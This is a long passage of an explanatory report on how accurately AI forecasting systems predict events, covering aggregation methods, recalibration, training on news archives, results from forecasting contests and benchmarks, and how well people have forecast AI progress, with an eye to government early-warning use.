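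Taking the plain average of the runs is the safer default for anyone who can't compare the methods themselves. Cassi instead has a language model read all the runs and decide. Alur and colleagues found that a model doing this gave too much weight to outliers and scored 0.1168, against 0.1140 for the plain average (lower is better). A supervisor that searched for facts to settle the disagreements, and overruled the average only when highly confident, did better at 0.1125. In Murphy's preliminary tests, however, a similar method did worse than averaging.

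Whether they used the mean or the median made almost no difference on Alur and colleagues' questions, but for rare events the choice can determine whether anyone acts. Suppose three runs on the water question give 2%, 5% and 20%. A forecaster can combine them by taking the mean, the median, or the average of their log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. On the log-odds scale, a move from 2% to 4% is about as large as a move from 20% to 33%, because each roughly doubles the odds.

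| Rule | 2%, 5%, 20% | If the highest run gave 90% | If the lowest run gave 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9% | 32% | 8% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Average of log-odds | 6% | 18% | 1% |

The official from the previous section who would act at 8% would do so on the mean, and do nothing on the other two.

The right rule depends on why the runs disagree. If one run is right and nobody knows which, the mean is the correct probability. If all three are noisy readings of the same evidence, the log-odds average is better, though a single run that wrongly concludes the question is settled can pull it close to zero. The median resists such errors, but it would also ignore a run that had found the one document that mattered. In Murphy's example, the outlier was right. For a warning system, the best course is to use the mean, show officials the whole range, and have a person read the run that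 disagrees.

Disagreement between forecasts is also easy to miss when the probabilities are small. Alexander asked both companies' programs for the probability of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%. These differ by only 1.2 percentage points, but the second is more than twice the first, which matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on preparing for such a treaty.

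### Recalibrating the result

Language models have tended to hedge, giving 60% when the evidence supported 85%. Platt scaling corrects this by stretching forecasts away from 50%:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

Here p is the original forecast, p′ is the corrected one and ln is the natural logarithm. The value of a sets how far to stretch the forecasts, and b shifts them all up or down. Developers can fit a and b to questions that have resolved. Alur and colleagues instead took a = √3 (about 1.73) from earlier research and set b to zero. This improved their score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Metaculus found an average gain of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions when it applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from two of its tournaments.

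The same formula lowers a 9% chance of attacks on water utilities to 1.8%, 6% to 0.9% and 5% to 0.6%. An official who would act at 8%, or even at 2%, would now do nothing. Most of the evidence for the correction comes from forecasts higher than these, since Alur and colleagues' largest gains were on forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. The Brier score would also show little of the harm because it barely separates 3% from 0.3%, as FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) acknowledges.

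Newer models may not need the correction. Cassi told Bastani and colleagues that current models are broadly well calibrated and that it does not adjust their forecasts. Murphy found that the correction brought no clear gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though it had helped an older model a little. A correction fitted to an older model could make a newer one overconfident, so a warning office should refit or drop the correction whenever it changes models.

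Some developers set limits instead. Murphy's program never submits a forecast below 2% or above 98%. This protects against a run that gives 0.01% by mistake, but it means the program can't distinguish a 1-in-100 danger from a 1-in-1,000 one, and every forecast would trigger an alarm set at 1%.

### What a scaffold is worth

Metaculus runs regular tournaments for forecasting bots and asks developers how they built them. After the autumn 2025 tournament, 39 developers responded, including 29 prize winners. Among the winners, 86% combined several forecasts. Winners used 1.75 research sources on average, compared with one for the other developers, and typically called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with seven. Winners who set upper and lower limits or explicitly calculated base rates also tended to score higher than winners who did not.

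Much of this did not replicate in spring 2026, when Metaculus compared 33 features across 42 bots. Bots that used more sources scored slightly higher, and bots that combined forecasts scored slightly lower. Bots that moved their forecasts further from 50% also scored lower. Limits and base rates made no visible difference. With 33 features, one or two would look significant by chance, and none was significant after correcting for this.

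Surveys of this kind cannot separate the effect of a method from the skill of the people who choose it. Alur and colleagues provide better evidence because they changed one part of the system at a time. Their experiments suggest that combining forecasts and searching carefully both help.

Metaculus also estimated how much the whole scaffold adds. In autumn 2025, the five best bots beat a plain version of their model by 5 to 11 points per question, on a scale that compares each forecast with those of other entrants. New models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold was worth roughly nine months of progress (the range was about six to twelve). Those five bots were the winners and were partly lucky, so a typical buyer should expect a smaller gain. People in the field, however, told Alexander that the estimate was too low. His rough scores from August 2026, published in Astral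 Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, were 20 for the best plain model and 30 for the best scaffolded one, a gap of about eleven months at the same pace.

The gain from changing scaffolds depends on the model. FutureSearch reports that GPT-5.5 improved when moved from FutureSearch's scaffold to OpenAI's, at about four times the cost per forecast. Moving Claude Opus 4.8 to Anthropic's scaffold made no significant difference at matched effort. A buyer who changes the model therefore needs to retest the scaffold.

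### Training a model on old news

Developers can also train the model itself to forecast, but outcomes arrive slowly and prediction platforms have too few questions. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, instead used about 248,000 old news articles from five outlets, published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions from each article. Their example of the format asks for the name of Ukraine's next prime minister, with a deadline in July 2025. A second model removed questions that the article did not clearly answer and kept the best one per article. About 52,000 of the 745,000 drafted questions remained.

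They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries an answer and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. The model gives one answer and a probability q that it is right. The reward is:

- 1 + 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right
- −q² if it is wrong

The reward gives the model 1 point for a correct answer and adds a form of the Brier score. When the team rewarded only correct answers, the model's probabilities became unreliable. When they used only the Brier part, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. On a hard question where the best guess has a 10% chance of being right, giving that guess with 10% confidence scores 0.01 on average from the Brier part, while "Unknown" scores nothing, so guessing barely raises the reward. The extra point for a correct answer raises the average to 0.11, and with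 it the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

The danger in this method is leakage, meaning that later information reaches the model and lets it look up an answer instead of forecasting. The team took several precautions:

- They used fixed monthly archives of news, because search engines return pages that publishers have since updated, even with a date limit.
- They gave the model articles only up to a month before each question resolved.
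- They removed the answers from the questions. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer outright, despite instructions to avoid this, and training on uncleaned questions made the model worse.
- They tested on events from May to August 2025, after Qwen3's release, and from different news outlets.

The resulting model, OpenForecaster8B, got a better Brier score on 302 test questions than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about fifteen times its size, though some larger models gave the right answer more often. Metaculus notes that no small model trained this way has matched the best commercial models of its time. OpenForecaster8B is appealing because it costs little, and an agency could run it on its own machines with secret documents. Its reliance on news is a weakness for forecasting AI risk. Newspapers sometimes report events late, so some "forecasts" may concern things that had already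 happened. A model trained on news also can't learn about incidents that companies never disclosed.

### Keeping a forecast up to date

A warning system has to revise its forecasts as news comes in, but most tests do not measure this. Metaculus scores each bot on the forecast it holds at one moment. ForecastBench also leaves out adaptation, according to *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026).

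A warning can lose its value if the forecaster revises its estimate too slowly. In the water regulator's case, a break-in at one utility should raise the estimate from 5% to 15%, past the 10% that triggers emergency fixes. A forecaster that moved only halfway in log-odds would reach about 9%, and the regulator would wait. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) paired 1,613 news items with shifts in the Metaculus crowd's forecasts and found that language models often moved in the right direction but by too little. They tested only small open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

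Goel and colleagues tested stronger systems by replaying the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time. Agents could search articles up to the simulated date and revise their forecasts on 330 questions whenever they chose. Their forecasts became more accurate over the three months. But in early runs the DeepSeek and Qwen models submitted forecasts on the first day and then skipped forward, until the researchers added instructions to update. Several models also made overconfident mistakes because they treated notes they had written weeks earlier as established fact. A warning system with this fault could keep reporting that a risk is low after the evidence no longer supports that judgement.

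*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 230 events, with several fixed forecast dates per event so that every model faced the same news at the same time. With research tools, the models' average Brier score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third. Without tools, it stayed flat. These scores use a version of the Brier score for questions with several possible answers, so they are not comparable with those above. The gains came mostly at dates when more new evidence had appeared. Letting models keep notes between dates cut research costs by a median of 24%, but improved the scores of only six of the twelve. A cautious operator would therefore run some forecasts with the notes and some from scratch, and investigate any differences.

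Cost limits how often a forecast can be rerun. In FutureSearch's tests, a forecast with a leading model cost about $1. At that price, 200 questions a day would cost $73,000 a year. At the $8 Alexander paid, they would cost $584,000, nearly twice the whole budget of the scanning group Sentinel. Most of the improvement comes when there is news, so it makes sense to rerun a question whenever a scanner finds something relevant. A monthly rerun is still worth paying for, because a lack of news is also evidence. For example, if the risk of an attack is steady and comes to 5% over a year, then after six months without one, the risk for the rest of the year is about 2.5%.

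## How accurate AI forecasters are on questions that resolve within months

The best evidence of AI forecasters' accuracy comes from live contests, in which AI systems and people forecast events before anyone knows the outcome. Metaculus runs two, FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup, and the Forecasting Research Institute runs a third, ForecastBench. By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems were about level with the best human forecasters in all three. Most of the debate is now about how to interpret these results.

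Earlier claims of this kind deserve less trust because they came from backtests, in which a system "forecasts" events that have already happened. In 2024, for example, Phan and colleagues reported that a language model had beaten the Metaculus crowd, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952 on 177 old questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus' own analyses and other research, the model led only after the researchers recalibrated its forecasts but not the crowd's, and the result did not hold on other questions.

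### Ten professionals against ten bots

In each FutureEval contest, ten professional forecasters, among the most accurate on the platform, answer some of the same questions as the bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and the professionals forecast on 99 of them. Typical questions asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, or whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. All the questions resolved by the end of May.

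Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It picked the ten best bots by their results on questions the professionals had not answered, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The contest uses a logarithmic score. For a yes-or-no question it is:

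Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(p_bots / p_professionals)

Each p is the probability that a team gave to what happened. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The table gives the average score for each contest, from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The third column converts the scores into probabilities, and the conversion is exact only for yes-or-no questions.

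| Contest | Head-to-head score | Probability the bots gave to the actual outcome, relative to the professionals | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower | 0.036 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower | 0.079 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower | 0.001 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 18% lower | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower | 0.247 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower | 0.935 |

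Each p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the teams were equally good. The spring 2026 p-value counts only gaps in the professionals' favour. If it counted gaps in both directions, as the summer one does, it would be about 0.49.

The bots did not gain on the professionals in the first year. Some of the movement in the gap came from changes in the contest. In late 2024 the bot "team" was a single bot. In early 2025, as Wilson and Bash describe, the organisers added numeric and multiple-choice questions, and the bots did worst on the multiple-choice ones. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the gap nearly disappeared.

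The two teams also disagreed less over time. The number of shared questions barely changed between April–June 2025 (93) and spring 2026 (99), but the 95% confidence interval around the average score narrowed from about ±8.6 points to ±3.6, so scores on individual questions must have varied much less. This could be because the bots improved or because the professionals relied more on language models. Many professionals now use these models for research, so the contest probably compares bots with people who are using AI. In one experiment with 991 people, an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo improved human forecasts by 24–28%.

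Neither 2026 result proves that the teams are equal. The interval for spring runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals could still have a modest lead. One surprise can also decide a contest of this size. Suppose the professionals give an event 5%, the bots give it 1%, and it happens. The bots would score −161 on that question, which would lower their average over 99 questions by 1.6 points, more than the gap in spring. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots had larger margins on the questions they won.

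A government that buys one AI forecaster can expect less accurate forecasts than a team of ten good ones would give. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, and nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot. By summer only four professionals ranked above every bot, though professionals still took six of the top ten places. Combining bots improves accuracy if the bots are good, but Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08, about as badly as the bots of 2024. In spring, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, and larger teams did worse. An agency could therefore buy two or three systems with good records and average their forecasts, and would gain little from buying more.

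Early warnings mostly involve yes-or-no questions, and in spring the bots scored lower on those (−2.51 on 63 questions) than on numeric ones (3.47 on 21 questions). Metaculus cautions against reading much into such small samples.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, open to people and bots. In summer 2025, the best of Metaculus' own simple bots came 37th of 551. In spring 2026, a specialised system from Preseen came third. On 20 August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). An AI then won the Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026), and AI systems took the top two places (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026).

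This is weaker evidence than the team contest. Luck matters a lot over fifty questions, and the winner among hundreds of entrants has nearly always been lucky. The more bots enter, the more likely it is that the lucky winner is a bot. Even de Neufville, who works with Preseen and so has an interest in AI forecasting, called the placings "more like exhibition results".

He also suggests why the bots improved. He used to think that human judgement, the sense of how things usually go, was central to forecasting. He now suspects that people rely on it largely because they lack time for analysis, and a program can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the election board's PDF files. The bots' remaining faults include failing to read some web pages, overconfidence, and missing connections that other forecasters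 make.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is larger and more automated, with 500 questions in each round. A program writes half of them, the dataset questions, from templates using public data on subjects such as armed conflict, share prices and economic statistics. These typically ask whether a figure will be higher on a given date than it is now. The organisers take the other half, the market questions, from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. For these, entrants see the platform's probability as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due.

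In October 2025, the best AI model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?* The trend pointed to parity around November 2026. The superforecasters' score comes from 39 people who answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024, while AI systems have answered new sets ever since.

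In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, the strongest, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The lower p-values are somewhat stronger evidence of a real gap. AI systems had already caught up on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system was now the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

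Because the people and the machines answered different questions, the organisers have to adjust for difficulty. On a market question, they measure difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. On a dataset question there is no price, so they estimate difficulty from how well all the entrants did. For market questions, the calculation is:

Adjusted score = average of (forecaster's squared error − market's squared error)

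Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

C is the market's average squared error over all the market questions so far. On the 57 market questions from July 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. C was 0.0769 on 11 August 2026, which gave them an index of 75.6.

An index value is hard to interpret without its date, because C changes as questions resolve. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's published data, showed that C rose by 37% between April and August 2026. This lowered the superforecasters' index on market questions from 80.3 on 9 April to 75.6 on 10 August, although none of their forecasts had changed. Over the same period, the best AI system's index rose from 75.8 to 76.6. The formula implies that the leading AI went from about 0.002 worse than the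 market price to 0.022 better, a much larger improvement than the rise of 0.8 index points suggests.

The overall index averages the market and dataset scores. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), a column written by mid-September 2026, gives scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people, and just over 61 for language models without special preparation. A forecaster who always gave 68.9% to the outcome that happened would also score 68.9, and one who always said 50% would score 50. Even the best forecasters, human or machine, are therefore closer to guessing than to certainty.

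The superforecaster score behind the parity finding comes from forecasts that 39 people made two years ago. The benchmark weights its two halves equally, so their 57 resolved market questions count for as much of that score as their 521 resolved dataset questions.

### Objections to the comparison

The institute warns that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time, that new results could change the ranking, and that the evidence fits parity between AI and superforecasters better than AI superiority. It announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 and, according to Harford, was still gathering their forecasts in September. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July report as the evidence from ForecastBench, so the institute had apparently not yet published the new comparison.

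The sharpest criticism came from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise. It cites research showing that teams beat individuals. This is a fair objection to any claim that AI has overtaken the best that people can do, but it applies less to FutureEval, which combines ten professionals' forecasts on new questions each season.

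Good Judgment also said that Metaculus had found professionals ahead "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest. That was true of the four contests up to mid-2025, but the two 2026 contests were close.

ForecastBench's choice of questions is harder to defend. Good Judgment, which takes its own topics from decision-makers, complained that the benchmark's supposedly difficult market questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can answer either fairly well by looking up statistics. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* recounts that some superforecasters had raised the same objection in an earlier survey by the institute. One of them added that, because new AI systems keep entering, some system would eventually beat the human score by chance.

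Harford also worried that the difficulty adjustment might not be good enough. Dominus checked this for market questions and found that the average forecaster does better relative to the market when the market is least certain, so the mix of questions can affect the scores. Correcting for the mix changed the superforecasters' adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, which is too little to matter. The adjustment also assumes that prediction markets are as accurate now as in 2024. If they have improved, perhaps because AI systems trade on them, beating them has become harder and the index understates the accuracy of newer entrants.

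### Beating the price or copying it

An entrant could do well on market questions by copying the price it sees. Good Judgment noted that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices in its prompts. Dominus calculated that an entrant that submitted every price unchanged would have had an index of about 70.9 on 11 August 2026. The superforecasters were 4.7 points above this "copier line" and Cassi was 5.7 points above it.

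Dominus tested 527 entrants that had at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better. Only Cassi (p = 0.004 before the correction) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) came close to being significantly better.

The headline figure makes the systems look somewhat worse than they were. Dominus describes the 442 as losing to the price ForecastBench showed them, but the benchmark's score uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer and more accurate. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. Some of the 442 may therefore have been as accurate as the price in their prompts. Measured against that older price, 204 of the 273 systems on the public leaderboard (75%) did no better than copying it.

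Cassi's p-value is also too low, because the institute chose Cassi for leading a leaderboard that included some of the same questions. Dominus argues that the p-value needs no correction because the institute named Cassi in July, before the analysis, but naming it early does not remove this bias. The superforecasters' result does not have this problem.

Another of Dominus's comparisons is more relevant to warning systems. ForecastBench runs its own plain language models on the same market questions with and without the market price. The typical run scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it, still below the copier line. These models had no search tools, so specialised systems would surely do better without prices. But there is no busy market on whether an AI agent will enter a water utility's control systems next year. Scores that depend on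 a price, and on nobody having manipulated it, are a poor guide to how accurate such a forecast would be. ForecastBench's dataset questions are a better guide because they have no price to copy. So is FutureEval, which hides the human forecasts, though its bots may find prices for similar questions elsewhere.

The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one of them wrote that the current price of 36% was "about right". Copying a good price is sensible, but the superforecasters' advantage was knowing when to depart from it.

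The Financial Times tested an AI system on forecasting the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment's summary, the test covered decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls to keep the AI from using later knowledge. The AI only matched the market. Its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers, and the newspaper concluded that it "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs". Superforecasters beat the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, at which the Fed cut rates, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%.

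This is weak evidence for a general human advantage. The Fed meets eight times a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen decisions. Going from 92% to 100% on an event that happens improves the Brier score on that question by only 0.0064, and a forecaster who often says 100% will eventually be wrong and score very badly. The Fed market is also one of the most closely watched in the world, so matching it is a good result. The test does show that an AI forecaster may add nothing where its sources already include a good probability. An official who sees the AI and the market agree should therefore count them as one piece of evidence.

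### How much room there is above the best humans

Some sceptics expect AI forecasters to stop improving about where they are now. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. They argue that much of the remaining error is irreducible because the world is partly unpredictable.

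Even a forecaster who knows an event's true chance, q, gets an average Brier score of q(1 − q), which is 0.21 for an event with a 30% chance. There is disagreement about how much of today's forecasting error is irreducible in this sense.

In 2010, the researcher Daniel Reeves and his colleagues compared prediction markets with simple statistical models on American football games and film box-office revenue. The markets' typical error was only 3% smaller for football and 6% smaller for films. That such a small gain came from markets full of motivated people suggests there may be little room for more accurate forecasts.

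In a reply on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argued that football is a misleading example because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep games unpredictable. Even in football, the market improved on the better statistical model by half as much as that model gained from knowing how good the two teams were. World events leave more room for skill than football does. Good forecasters beat a naive guess by 0.04 Brier points in football, and professionals beat it by 0.13 on Metaculus questions.

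Alexander also tried to estimate how accurate AI forecasters could become, on a scale where GPT-4 scores about 0, professional forecasters 35 and perfect foresight 100. Using three analogies, including one with how far chess programs have surpassed human champions, he got scores of 56, 65 and 85 for the best possible AI. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will become far better than the top human forecasters. The numbers are rough, as he says, and he relied on AI for some of the arithmetic.

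His examples translate these scores into probabilities. Suppose an event is going to happen and a good prediction market puts it at 50%. The best possible AI would, on average, put it between 54% and 62%. If the same shift in log-odds applied to the water regulator's 5% risk of a wave of attacks, and the attacks were coming, the estimate would rise to between 6% and 8%, still below the 10% at which the regulator acts. This is an average, and on some questions a better forecaster would move much further. But smarter models alone are unlikely to give a regulator a clear alarm.

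The contests do not yet show whether AI forecasters have reached a ceiling near the human level. FutureEval's bots have been level with the professionals for two seasons, which could mean that their accuracy has stopped improving or that it is still rising and has just reached the human level. If the bots led by five points or more in 2027, the ceiling would have to be higher than Narayanan and Kapoor think. With about 100 shared questions, a lead of two or three points would be hard to tell from luck.

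It can also be wrong to call uncertainty about concealed dangers "irreducible". Attackers may already have set a date, and someone who knew what they know could give a probability of attack close to 100%. Better access to information would therefore reduce the uncertainty, even if better reasoning could not.

Even if AI forecasters never became more accurate than humans, they would have a large practical advantage. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters for a problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A warning office could ask an AI system of similar accuracy hundreds of questions a day.

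### Events the contests leave out

A good contest score is evidence about questions that resemble the contest's, and the dangers a warning system exists for mostly don't.

Errors in forecasts of rare events are especially hard to detect. If a bot gives 1% to each of 100 independent events whose true chance is 3%, there is about a one-in-five chance that at most one of them will happen, and the bot will then look well calibrated. A single season of FutureEval has too few questions to reveal such an error. ForecastBench has thousands, and on about half of its market questions the price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. But the entrants already knew from the price that the event was unlikely or nearly certain.

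The evidence on accuracy only partly covers novel events. Good Judgment's Warren Hatch argues that when data are sparse and conditions are changing, "machines are backward looking by definition". The company's favourite example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures markets swung towards expecting the Fed to stop raising rates and superforecasters, correctly, barely changed their forecasts. This is a single case, chosen by a firm that sells human forecasts. A better reason for caution is that human and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated the speed of AI progress, so their accuracy on elections and vehicle sales may not carry over to questions about AI.

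At least one live comparison is closer to the danger of a seizure of power. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, compares experts' probabilities with those of Metaculus users and three AI forecasters, from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). The experts' forecasts cover only six main events, too few to rank the forecasters, but repeated surveys of this kind would build a track record.

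The contests also test forecasts only a few months ahead. Every question in the spring contest resolved within five months of the contest's start. In early 2026, Good Judgment noted that most of the ForecastBench questions resolved by then were short-range and that the longer ones were still pending. Preparing for a biological attack or for the loss of control of an AI system could take years. A forecaster's record on three-month questions shows that it can find and weigh current news, but forecasts several years ahead depend less on current news and more on assumptions about how technology and politics will develop.

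Contest organisers avoid events that the people involved would hide, because each question needs an answer that becomes public by a fixed date. If plotters abandon a coup, or a company never reports that its model broke into another firm's systems, there is no outcome to score. An AI forecaster could therefore come first in all three contests while failing to predict any such event.

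## How well forecasters have predicted AI progress

People who forecast elections, prices and vehicle deliveries well may not forecast AI well. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. Forecasts generally matched how often events happened across 12 subject areas, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The speed of AI progress matters more to a warning system than most subjects, because it determines when a model could first do the harm that officials fear.

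Most of the evidence is about human forecasters. AI forecasters caught up with the best human forecasters only in 2026, and few of their forecasts about AI have resolved since. Alexander writes that the top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year.

### The record since 2022

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of them concerned AI: scores on three benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and the year in which an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred a 9.7% chance and experts 24.6%, according to the institute's *What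 did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so a general lack of skill doesn't explain the superforecasters' errors on AI. The forecasters didn't underestimate progress in every technology, either. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The four misses on AI are weaker evidence than they seem because all four depended on how fast language models improved, so one surprise could account for them all.

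Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed forecasts from a survey of 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close to the actual results on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, they expected 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. They were too optimistic about a test of fixing real software faults, where they expected 88% and the best score was 80.9%.

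The forecasters did much worse on the abilities that matter for misuse. On Cybench, a set of professional hacking-competition tasks, they expected a top score of 62%, but the best model reached 82%. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI read the reasons some respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts. Some had ignored the existing trend and based their forecasts on how hard the test looked. Others thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

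Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Benjamin Todd had argued in March 2025 that AI might match human abilities by 2030. He also sits on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute behind the 2022 tournament runs and which surveys more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. His own forecasts were higher than most, and they were still too low on the two benchmarks in this table:

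| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (his own) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (his own) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

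METR, a group that tests AI models, measures the length of a software task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. It defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model completes at a given success rate, here 80%.

According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts did better, and only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic. Forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

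Scoring forecasts before their deadline exaggerates how much they underestimate progress. In October 2026, a forecast for December could already be shown to be too low if the outcome had passed it, but a forecast that was too high could not be shown to be wrong until the deadline. Todd's own median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. The 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey avoid this bias because their questions had reached their deadlines. Both still show underestimation, but the 2025 survey shows less of it.

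### The Millennium Prize forecast

In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem within the year. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for solving each of these seven mathematical problems, and mathematicians had solved one by the time of the forecast.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Its agents had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million (Daily Baltic, *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*, 2026). According to OpenAI, its GPT-6 Astra model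 then took 17 hours to turn the proof into a form that a computer could check (Willison, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also one of the seven, followed in November (Kahn, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, 2026).

Older forecasts were further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054. Todd himself gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave it a 60% chance by 2040. These forecasts all missed the same event, so they count as one large error that many people made.

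The forecasters had few past cases to work from. One solution in about 25 years is a rate of 4% a year, or 2% for the remaining half of 2026, so a forecast of 5% allowed for only a small effect from AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland thought even 4% a year was too high, because the problems had existed for about a century on average. But he gave a 40% chance of a solution by 2030, twice the panel's median of about 20%. The biggest influence on him was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. That implied a solution around the middle of 2026, and a rival company solved one in September.

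Outsiders also lacked information. Willison recounts that two mathematicians had worked with AI tools for almost a year and had a breakthrough on 15 August, three weeks before OpenAI's agents finished. OpenAI used a model it had not released. In June, public sources could not have told a forecaster about the breakthrough, which had not happened yet, and they contained no test results from the unreleased model. Warnings about dangerous abilities have the same weakness, because outsiders will probably be unable to test the first model that has them.

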